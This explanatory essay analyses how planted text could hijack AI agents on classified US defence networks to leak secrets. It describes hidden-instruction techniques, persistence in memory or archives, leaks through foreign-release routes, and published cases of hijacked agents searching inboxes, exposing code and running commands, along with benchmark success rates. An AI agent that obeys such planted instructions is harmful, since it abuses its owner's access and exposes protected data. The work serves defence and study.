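# Exfiltration of classified data through hijacked AI agents

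## Classified networks, AI agents and prompt injection

Exfiltration is the movement of data to someone who is not allowed to have it. On a classified network, this usually means an insider carrying documents out or an intruder breaking in and copying them. Language models have opened another route, which requires neither a disloyal insider nor a stolen password. When an organisation connects a model to its files to do office work, an adversary can plant text where the model will read it, and the model may act on that text using the access its owner gave it.

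Understanding such a leak takes some acquaintance with two subjects that rarely meet: the rules by which a government separates its secrets, and the way software built on language models takes in text and acts on it. The United States is the best-documented case, because its Defense Department has given language models to more than half of its workforce and its officials discuss the programme in public. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, though a formal change of name needs an act of Congress.)

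### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The US government classifies information at three levels. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, defines each level by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only several hundred officials may classify new information. Everyone else who writes from classified material carries the source markings over into the new document, paragraph by paragraph. A summary of Secret reports is therefore normally Secret, though a paragraph that draws only on unclassified lines may be marked unclassified.

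Other markings control sharing with foreign governments. A paragraph marked NOFORN may not be shared with any foreign national, while one marked REL TO may be shared with the countries whose codes follow. To give an ally more than the markings allow, a headquarters needs approval from a foreign disclosure officer, and analysts usually have to rewrite the text first so that it doesn't reveal the source.

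Classification is slow, and the Pentagon wants AI to do part of it. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's reference for every original classification decision. The Air Force had earlier complained of high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed with the complaint but told Lawrence that automation could also speed up misclassification, and that an adversary might get information from an ally with weak security that it could not get from American systems. Aggregation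 is another problem, because an adversary can piece together a secret from fragments that are each harmless.

To see a classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. For the most sensitive material, the government enforces need-to-know with compartments, which are groups of secrets that each have their own access list. Some compartments protect intelligence sources and methods, while others, called special access programs, protect things such as particular weapons. Compartments apply across the classification levels rather than forming a fourth level above Top Secret, so even a person with a Top Secret clearance can't see a compartment's material without being on its list. Outside compartments, need-to-know depends much more on custom than on physical or technical barriers. In 2010 the Army intelligence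 analyst Chelsea Manning used an analyst's ordinary access to copy some 250,000 diplomatic cables from the Secret network.

AI assistants make this arrangement harder to maintain. Fortune (2026) asked what would happen to compartments if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets. The worry is strongest for a model trained on secret documents, because it has no access list for the individual facts it has learned. An agent that fetches documents on request is easier to confine, because the file server can still deny its requests. But the agent can search everything the server allows in minutes, so a person's limited time no longer restricts how much is searched.

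Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below the classified levels. It is unclassified government data that law or policy requires staff to protect and to review before release, such as export-controlled technical drawings and medical records. Most of the Pentagon's AI agents work at this level.

### The networks and the cloud levels

The department runs separate networks for different classification levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified work, including CUI, and connects to the internet through gateways the department monitors. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. People usually call the more highly classified of two networks the high side and the other the low side.

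Commercial AI models mostly run in cloud data centres, which the department describes with a separate set of terms called Impact Levels. These are security categories for cloud systems under the Defense Information Systems Agency, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains. Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers Secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

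| Network | Highest data it carries | Corresponding cloud level | Connection to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRNet | CUI | Impact Level 5 | Yes, through monitored gateways |
| SIPRNet | Secret | Impact Level 6 | No direct connection |
| JWICS | Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | Impact Level 7 | No direct connection |

Data still moves between networks that have no direct connection. Reports, imagery and messages constantly move up from less classified networks, and some products have to move back down or across to an ally. A device called a cross-domain guard inspects data passing between networks of different classification and blocks what the rules forbid, but designers built guards with documents and human senders in mind.

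### What an agent does

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools such as search, file access or email in a loop until it finishes a task, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question.

A language model only produces text, so an agent relies on tool calls to do things such as open files. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, software outside the model runs the request and adds the result to the model's input for its next output. That software acts under an account, either the user's or one that administrators created for the agent. A file server can check whether that account may open a document, but not why the model requested it.

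A hypothetical agent on a Secret network summarises incoming reports for a headquarters and drafts versions that the headquarters can release to a partner country. When a report arrives, the agent calls one tool to open it and another to search for earlier reports on the same subject, several of which it also opens. It looks up what the partner may see, then writes a full summary for the staff and a less detailed one for the partner. Finally, it calls a tool to put the partner's version in a queue for the disclosure officer. By that point the model's input contains the developer's standing instructions, the new report, several older Secret documents and the disclosure rules, all in one continuous text.

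### Why planted text can steer a model

Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate input for commands. It takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes from it how likely each possible next token is. Developers insert special markers to show which parts come from them, from the user and from a tool, and they train models to give the developer's part priority. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model learns the priority only from training examples. Training makes the model less likely to follow a command in the wrong part of the sequence, but does not rule it out.

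Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a person types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and a careless program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model uses the same computation to understand a report and any instructions inside it.

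Simon Willison, a programmer, named the attack prompt injection in September 2022. The term covers any text that someone places in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. It differs from jailbreaking, in which the users themselves try to get a model to break its developer's rules. In the cases that matter for a classified network, the user is the victim of an outsider, who writes a web page, email or document that the user's agent opens in the normal course of work. An agent that then follows the outsider's instructions while using its owner's access is a hijacked agent. To leak data, the agent must have access to private data and a way to send it out, in addition to reading the hostile text. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

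Filtering instructions out of incoming documents is difficult because military paperwork is full of legitimate ones. Reports ask recipients to acknowledge by a certain hour. A handling caveat at the top of a Secret report is also an instruction within the data, and the hypothetical agent has to obey it when it drafts the partner's version. Whether a sentence is an order to the agent, an order to somebody else or a quotation of an order depends on context, and an attacker can phrase an order in many ways. This suggests but does not prove that separating instructions from data is impossible. Test results also suggest this, although the success rate of attacks varies widely with the model and the attacker's persistence.

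### Agents on the unclassified network

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), describes the portal as certified for CUI and Impact Level 5, and Gemini's answers as grounded in Google Search. Grounding is meant to reduce invented facts, but it also routinely brings text from the open web into the model's input. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added in August 2026.

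Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* that staff had built over 103,000 agents for those networks in less than five weeks. They used a Gemini tool called Agent Designer, which assembles an agent from a task description in ordinary language, with no programming. By mid-April 2026 the agents had run 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person using one agent once. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent, and since a popular agent may account for thousands, a great many must have had hardly any use. The official who supplied the figures said the current rate was 180,000 sessions a week. This is below the average implied by the total, so either use had peaked early or the two numbers cover different periods. Popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, and a human should review each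 draft before submitting it.

The totals have grown since. In June the department's AI office reported "hundreds of thousands of AI agents" and 1.6 million people who had used the portal (CDAO, 2026). In September, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported that 1.7 million of a workforce of three million had used it, and that about 500,000 of them used generative AI more or less daily. The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, cited a senior official whose figure for a single week was higher than Harper's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. Both figures cannot be right if they define a user the same way, so the user counts are best treated as rough.

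It is also unclear how much these agents can do. An unnamed official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, "I can't build agents", and complained that other programs could not connect to GenAI.mil and that it could not work inside an email inbox. Yet that July the portal's task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. The most likely explanation is that the official meant something more powerful than the assistants that Agent Designer produces. If so, many of the 103,000 agents can do little outside the portal, which would limit the damage a hijacked one could do.

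### Agents on the classified networks

Announcements of AI on classified networks are well ahead of confirmed use. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised staff leading models "at all classification levels". In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Google's agents would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret" (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). On 1 May the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and the announcements gave no date for the models' availability. In late September, Michael's deputy, James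 Mazol, still spoke of deployment as a plan, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to SIPRNet, JWICS and the special access programs.

Some models were on classified networks well before that. Anthropic's Claude was the first, through the software company Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence feeds for commanders and helps them choose targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that Maven's users had doubled since January to over 100,000. After a dispute over limits on military use, the department began removing Claude. By September, Michael estimated that the move was about 90 per cent complete, with the Maven work already transferred and its users trying ChatGPT and Grok. Commercial models from several companies have therefore been in classified use, regardless of the status of the May agreements.

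It is harder to establish whether they work there as agents. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, from March 2026, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, says the department used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, in tightly controlled places on top of existing software. Newer evidence points towards more autonomy. For *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reviewed unpublished Palantir documents and found a tool called Maven Agent Studio, which gives users assistants with their own information and tools. In June the department launched Agent Network, whose agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn findings into options for commanders, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent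 Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The release did not name the networks and described development and fielding as still under way. Agents that scan intelligence systems almost have to run on classified networks, but that is an inference, and the published agent counts are for GenAI.mil.

One Maven feature resembles the hypothetical agent. The Palantir documents describe Machine-Assisted Disclosure, a portal for tracking foreign disclosure policy, processing requests and "auto-disseminating releasable products to ...". It includes a policy library that runs on a language model. It is unclear from CSIS's account whether the model helps decide what is released, or whether a person approves each product. Those details would determine how far planted text in a report could influence a release.

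Officials are aware of the general danger. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) feared that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices were beginning to deploy agents, that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026). As safeguards, the department points to its testing team and to the formal authorisation that GenAI.mil's agents hold at Impact Level 5. That authorisation attests to the platform's security controls, but does not show how an agent behaves when it opens a hostile document.

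Outsiders may find it harder to follow what happens next. A September 2026 executive order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Under the order, the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website now lists only two of its officials. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons declined in November to confirm who was running the Maven programme.

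## The three conditions for data theft and how a secret network can meet them

An outsider can steal secrets through a Pentagon AI agent only if that agent combines the three abilities of the lethal trifecta. Willison (2025) wrote *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* for ordinary people who connect AI tools to their own email and files, and did not discuss classified networks. Most of the argument also applies to those networks, but there is a serious objection to one part.

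### Why the three abilities together allow theft

The three conditions are that an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker controls and the model might take in. Models follow instructions in what they read, whoever wrote them, so an attacker who can get text to such an agent can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out.

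The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three abilities. An attacker can hijack an agent that has no private data, but there is nothing worth stealing. A stranger can't instruct an agent that reads only what its owner trusts. An agent that can't send anything out may still gather secrets on the attacker's orders, but the attacker never receives them.

One tool can supply all three abilities. Willison's example is a connector that gave agents access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It let an agent read public problem reports that anyone could file, open its owner's private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see. When researchers found such flaws in finished products, the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Users who combine tools themselves have no vendor to do this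 for them.

Taking an ability away makes an agent less useful. An email assistant, for example, is less helpful if it may not read mail from strangers or send replies. The security writer Bruce Schneier applied Willison's test to the agents that the note-taking company Notion added to its product. In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, Schneier (2025) remarked that the combination of abilities is "basically the point of AI agents".

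### Why Willison rejects filters

Some companies sell software that looks for planted instructions and blocks them, but leaves all three abilities in place. Willison is deeply suspicious of these products. Their makers typically advertise that they catch about 95 per cent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of blog posts, Willison (2026) calls 99 per cent a failing grade too.

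A filter's score is an average over many attacks, but a thief needs only one success and can keep trying. If a filter stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success after 14 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent, and after 45 it is about 90 per cent. With a 99 per cent filter, the attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and 230 for a 90 per cent chance, which is still not many emails. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that detects an attacker's usual trick may stop it every time, but an attacker who can see which attempts fail will change the trick.

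*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking using attacks that adapt in this way. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. A group of 500 human contestants competing for a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

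Newer systems resist prompt injection far better. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in a mode where automated checks approve or block each action. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts using 72 scenarios it had not shared with Anthropic, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that automated checks could catch an agent that installs a malicious software package during a normal-looking task.

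Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent, and these attempts were variations on 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent ones. They also concerned programming, and an agent that reads intelligence reports faces different text. The result is good evidence that hijacking has become much harder, but removing an ability from the agent gives stronger assurance, because it works however clever the planted text is.

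### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published four months after Willison's post and partly inspired by it, turns the argument into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
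- It changes state or communicates externally.

A new session begins when the model restarts with a fresh context window, the text the model can use. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, so the message never reaches the model. Alternatively, the developer can run the bot without access to real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which conditions it meets during a session. For example, it might start with internet access, then permanently lose its ability to communicate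 before it opens any internal system.

The main addition is the phrase "changes state". It covers actions such as deleting a file or editing a record, which can do damage even if no data leaves. Willison welcomed this, since the trifecta deals only with theft, but later updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection. Meta's diagram had marked an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state as "safe" if it has no private data, but such an agent can still cause harm. Meta accepted the criticism and revised the diagram, and the rule's developers now describe it as a minimum.

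Human approval is the weakest part of the rule, and Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. In Anthropic's August study, researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. Anthropic was arguing that its automated checks, which would have blocked 89 per cent of those actions, do better than people, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, the refusal rate is low, and a disclosure officer with a long queue of drafts is in a similar position to those testers.

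### The example agent and its private data

The hypothetical agent at the headquarters has the first ability because its job is to read secrets. Its summaries are useful largely because it can also search older reports on the same subject.

Its owners could narrow that access by using ordinary software to remove every paragraph marked NOFORN before the agent starts on the partner's version. But those are often the paragraphs that have to be rewritten for release, and the agent would need to read them to do that.

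Headquarters is under pressure to share more. Josh Wallin, the analyst who discussed the Pentagon's classification pilot with Lawrence, pointed out that over-classified information may not reach the organisations that need it "in a coalition environment where information sharing is critical to coordination". Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that by late November officials wanted to make a growing volume of classified material easier to manage. A tool that reads everything and drafts the releasable version is an obvious response to both problems.

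### How hostile text reaches a classified network

A network where every user has a clearance can still contain untrusted content, because a classification marking records how much harm a leak would do, not who wrote the text. An intercepted message may be Secret because of how an intelligence agency obtained it, even though the adversary wrote all of it.

Intercepted and captured material is therefore the most direct route. Intelligence services have long fed false information into channels they believed the other side was reading. A service could also plant instructions for a model in a message it expected someone to intercept or on a laptop it expected to lose. The instructions would have to survive selection, translation and excerpting by analysts, and most collected text never appears word for word in a finished report. This filtering offers less protection if an agent reads the raw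 material, where the volume is greatest and automation is most appealing.

Open-source feeds are the easiest route. Headquarters copy news articles, social media posts and commercial data from the internet to the secret network, and anyone can publish a web page. The attacker only needs to know which subjects interest the headquarters, not which page an analyst will pick. Defense News describes how attackers hide instructions in a blog post or PDF using white or tiny text. A person skimming the document before transferring it would see nothing odd, but the model would still receive the hidden text.

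Reports from partner countries carry some official trust, but the partner may have collected its material from the same open sources or may defend its own network less well. Partners also use AI. *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026) reports a NATO official's view that the alliance still lacks the policies it needs to share AI-generated intelligence, and that its 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds. If a partner's model copies a planted sentence into its summary, the sentence reaches the American agent under an ally's name. This is an inference, and the attack would work only if the first model repeated the sentence closely enough to keep its effect.

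Only people with accounts on a Secret network can send email there, so a stranger cannot simply write to the agent. But account holders forward documents and paste in text from elsewhere, and one of them may be the attacker. Software is another source of outside text, and one that is easier to overlook. Government teams import commercial and open-source programs with manuals, code comments and error messages written by outside developers, and an agent may read this text while using or fixing a program. Even a new tool's description goes into the model's input.

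The case for these routes is based on how classified networks operate, and how often hostile text arrives by each one is unknown. There is firmer evidence that another kind of hostile content has entered such networks.

### The agent.btz infection of 2008

In October 2008, analysts at the National Security Agency noticed a signal coming from inside the military's classified systems. It came from agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that was trying to contact a controlling computer for instructions. Nakashima (2011) reported in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* that the worm was on both SIPRNet (Secret) and JWICS (Top Secret). The worm had turned up on another NATO government's military computers four months earlier.

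The worm copied itself onto every thumb drive plugged into an infected computer, and each drive could then infect the next machine. Officials thought the infection most likely began when a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. They collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

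William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, was more certain. In *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), he wrote that a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, creating a "digital beachhead" on classified and unclassified systems. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) quotes officers involved in the cleanup who could not tell who was responsible, and notes that the security firm Symantec had put the worm's family in its lowest risk category. Lynn replied that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service. He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, which he said "kind of makes the point".

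Who wrote the worm matters little here, because a weak worm that reached the Top Secret network by accident is at least as worrying as one a spy sent there deliberately. In a Council on Foreign Relations *Foreign Affairs LIVE* talk, Lynn admitted that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, whose command was supposed to help defend the networks, asked how many computers were on them and still had no answer after more than a month.

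Agent.btz is imperfect evidence about planted text, because it was a program that a computer had to run. Administrators could stop it spreading by banning thumb drives, as the Pentagon did from November 2008 to February 2010, or by switching off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly inserted drive. The department has improved its defences since, so the same worm might not get far today. A sentence planted in a news article doesn't need a feature that starts programs. It enters through an approved transfer because somebody at headquarters wants the article, and the agent reads it as part of its normal work, which administrators could not prevent without switching off the agent.

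### The air-gap objection

The main objection to applying the trifecta here is that a network separated from the internet by what security engineers call an air gap lacks the third ability. Agent.btz is the best evidence for this objection. The worm got in, but officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged that it reached a controlling computer or put secret documents in enemy hands. Shachtman had argued a year earlier that SIPRNet's connection to the internet was so thin that an intruder could hardly use a back door there, or even learn that the worm had opened one. One officer who took part in the clean-up said it was unclear whether any information got out, so the worm's failure is probable but not certain.

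Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security and former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, made a similar objection when discussing Ask Sage, a tool that lets Army users restrict which data commercial AI models can reach and keeps Army data apart from outside sources. Caspi, who is not an Army contractor, told Defense News that an organisation that runs the tool and suffers a prompt injection has an insider who is "sitting in one room, and it can't leave the room". He was describing the tool's restrictions on data, not a network's isolation, but the reasoning is the same. OpenAI applied it in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, which limits outgoing network requests so that a hijacked session has difficulty sending data to an attacker. An air gap imposes a stricter version of that limit on a whole network.

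Many people on a classified network are not allowed to see a given secret, but the objection treats everyone inside the network as trusted. Someone with a Secret clearance but no need-to-know for an operation is an outsider to that operation's reports. People without access to a compartment are outsiders to its contents, and a foreign partner's staff are outsiders to any paragraph marked NOFORN. For the purposes of the trifecta, an agent communicates externally whenever its output can reach a person who could not have opened the documents it drew on.

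By this test, the example agent has the third ability, since its purpose is to write something for a foreign government. If planted text causes it to include a detail from an older report in the partner's version, the detail leaves by the approved route, through the disclosure officer's queue and then a cross-domain guard. The headquarters summary may be a second route, if some of its readers have narrower access than the agent. Even saving a file to a shared folder exposes its contents to everyone who can open the folder. Meta's wording is more useful than Willison's here, because an administrator who asks whether the agent can change anything will think of the folder, but would miss it by asking only whether the agent can reach the internet.

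An attacker still needs a way to receive the stolen data. In the simplest case, an insider with an ordinary account plants an instruction in a document on the network and later reads what the agent produces. Chelsea Manning took diplomatic cables that an analyst's own access allowed, whereas this insider could receive material that only the agent's account can open. A foreign service would need a way to plant text, perhaps through a public web page, and somebody or something inside the partner's government that can read the releases. Wallin's worry about allies with weak security applies here. Well-funded intelligence services do recruit people in allied ministries, but a plan that depends on both is much harder to carry out than an attack on a commercial email assistant.

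### Where the objection holds

The air gap prevents theft by an attacker who can plant text but has no one in place to read the agent's output. The hijacked agent may collect any data it can reach, but its output goes to people who are cleared to see it. Most criminals, and probably many states, are attackers of this kind.

The air gap also makes it harder for attackers to practice. In one automated attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, a model interacted with the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each and observed the responses. Someone who plants text for a Secret network sees no responses, and may not know which model reads it or what its standing instructions are. The department loses part of this advantage when it uses commercial models, because an attacker can rehearse against the public version of the same product. The attacker would still be rehearsing without the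 agent's instructions and tools, but I know of no public test that measures how much this matters.

Isolation protects less against sabotage than against theft. Caspi's examples of what an enemy could do with a hijacked assistant include deleting records and biasing decisions, neither of which requires data to leave the network. OpenAI warns that planted text can still affect the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode.

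Whether data can be stolen depends on who receives the agent's output. If the example agent wrote only the headquarters summary, and everyone who could read it was cleared for every document the agent could open, Caspi's locked room would be a fair description. But the agent also writes a version for the partner, which has to leave the network each time the headquarters shares a report, and stolen data could leave with it.

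## How planted text takes over an agent and what it can then collect

### From an opened report to an unauthorised search

Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a news article, and staff at the headquarters copy the article into a report on the Secret network. When the report comes up in the queue and the agent opens it, the instructions take over the agent without any malicious program.

When the agent's file tool returns the report, all of the report's text joins the model's input, including any words too small or too pale for a person to notice. Normally the model would next request a search for earlier reports on the same subject. If the planted text works, the model adds a step to its plan, such as a search on a subject the attacker named, and may treat that step as part of the job. The search tool runs the request under its usual account and returns what it finds. Those documents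 also join the model's input, so the next request can build on them.

The model can search from a description of a topic, so the attacker doesn't need to know file names or code words. Planted text can also state a goal and leave the model to work out the steps, so the attacker doesn't need to stay in contact. The worm agent.btz, by contrast, tried to reach a controlling computer for instructions and may never have received any.

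A careful attacker would also want the agent to finish its real task, since a missing summary would raise questions. An officer who receives an ordinary summary has little reason to look at the searches behind it.

Security researchers have shown most of this sequence in commercial products. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) collected flaws he had found and reported to companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The one closest to the headquarters case was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office. In February 2024 a researcher found that a planted email could make Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information the user had not asked for, and prepare it for sending out. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

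Copilot also receives its user's name, job title and manager, and Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant an email that affects only a particular person's Copilot. Many military systems would give an agent similar details. Security staff could then test a suspicious report with their own accounts and get a normal summary, even though the same report would hijack the intelligence chief's agent.

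A hijack usually ends with the session, because the next one starts with fresh input. But Rehberger found in 2024 that planted text could be saved to ChatGPT's long-term memory and influence every later conversation. Hidden text can also persist when an agent has no memory feature, because the planted report stays in the archive and any later search that retrieves it gives the text to a model again.

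Developers can limit how much a hijacked agent collects. When Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in an endless series of tool calls, it stopped after ten. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. A hijacked agent would therefore probably leak a set of documents on one subject, not a collection as large as the 250,000 cables that Manning copied.

### Why access control lets the search through

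The file server checks the account's permissions for each document and correctly grants access. Computer scientists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf.

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a company that let customers run its compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so it had permission to write there. Customers could name a file to receive their debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the protected directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

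A programmer can repair Hardy's compiler by making it use the customer's permissions for files that the customer names. The same repair doesn't work for an agent, because the software would have to know whether each request came from the officer or the planted text. The officer's instructions and the planted text are in the same input, and the model's output doesn't reliably record which words produced it. The server's log will show that an authorised account opened an authorised document during working hours, as it would if the officer had wanted the document. If the agent had its own account, the log would show that software made the request, but not whose words prompted it.

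Vetting people before granting them clearances doesn't help much either, since in this case everyone with a clearance may be loyal. Outside compartments, need-to-know also depends largely on people restraining themselves because they know a colleague or an auditor may ask why they opened a file. A hijacked agent has no such restraint unless its developer has built it in.

A hijacked agent can use its borrowed authority to do more than read. In one of Rehberger's cases, a web page that ChatGPT visited caused a plugin to make a user's private code repositories public. The site hosting the code allowed the change because the plugin had the user's permission to change settings. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes many military uses of AI, tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on checking other people's software for security flaws, a task that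 companies advertise. They planted text in the software, and the agent ran their commands on the user's own computer. If the headquarters agent could run programs, an attacker who hijacked it could reach whatever its machine could reach.

### How often hijacking succeeds now

Older benchmarks such as AgentDojo (2024) mostly tested models against fixed attacks. A model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still fail against a new one, so recent tests use people or programs that keep changing their attacks.

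*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest of this kind, which involved the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios where agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They had to make the agent do something harmful without its user noticing, and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2 per cent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several companies, which suggests that an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

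Gray Swan also built a benchmark with model developers and two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It uses the contestants' strongest attacks, so it is much harsher than the contest average. The latest results, published in Anthropic's system card (safety document) for Claude Fable 5.1, cover 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, some of which involve stealing private data. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent against Claude Opus 5. The lowest success rate against another company's model was 9.2 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

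Gray Swan ran these tests, but Anthropic decided what to publish and has an interest in the comparison. It left out models that contestants had recently targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. That makes the comparison fairer, but an attacker who concentrated on Fable 5.1 would probably do better than 1.0 per cent. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. The rate was 0.0 per cent for agents that call tools, which the headquarters agent resembles more closely.

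A harder test produced very different figures. Gray Swan trained Shade, an attack program that learns from its failures, on the same 40 programming scenarios it was later scored on, with 200 attempts at each. An early version succeeded in 2.7 per cent of attempts against Opus 5. A version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 90.9 per cent, and at least once in every scenario. Anthropic's probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, reduced that to 18.2 per cent, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test far more generous to the attacker than real life, because outsiders can't train on the target and repeated attempts may alert somebody. That is reasonable, but the low figures depend just as heavily on Anthropic's assumptions about the attacker.

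Fable 5.1 did better. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.9 per cent of attempts without probes and 12.8 per cent with them. All the successes without probes came after a separate safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because it appeared to concern hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may therefore be very hard to hijack, but a system that passes some requests to an older model can be as easy to hijack as that model.

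These results make it hard to accept the most optimistic reading of the evidence, in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That reading is based on a real result, since no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. The article also gives Opus 5 a 2.0 per cent attack success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The later figure is 4.8 per cent, most likely because it includes nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

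The newer Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But when tested as an agent without Anthropic's usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. That matters if the attacker is an insider who can type to the agent directly.

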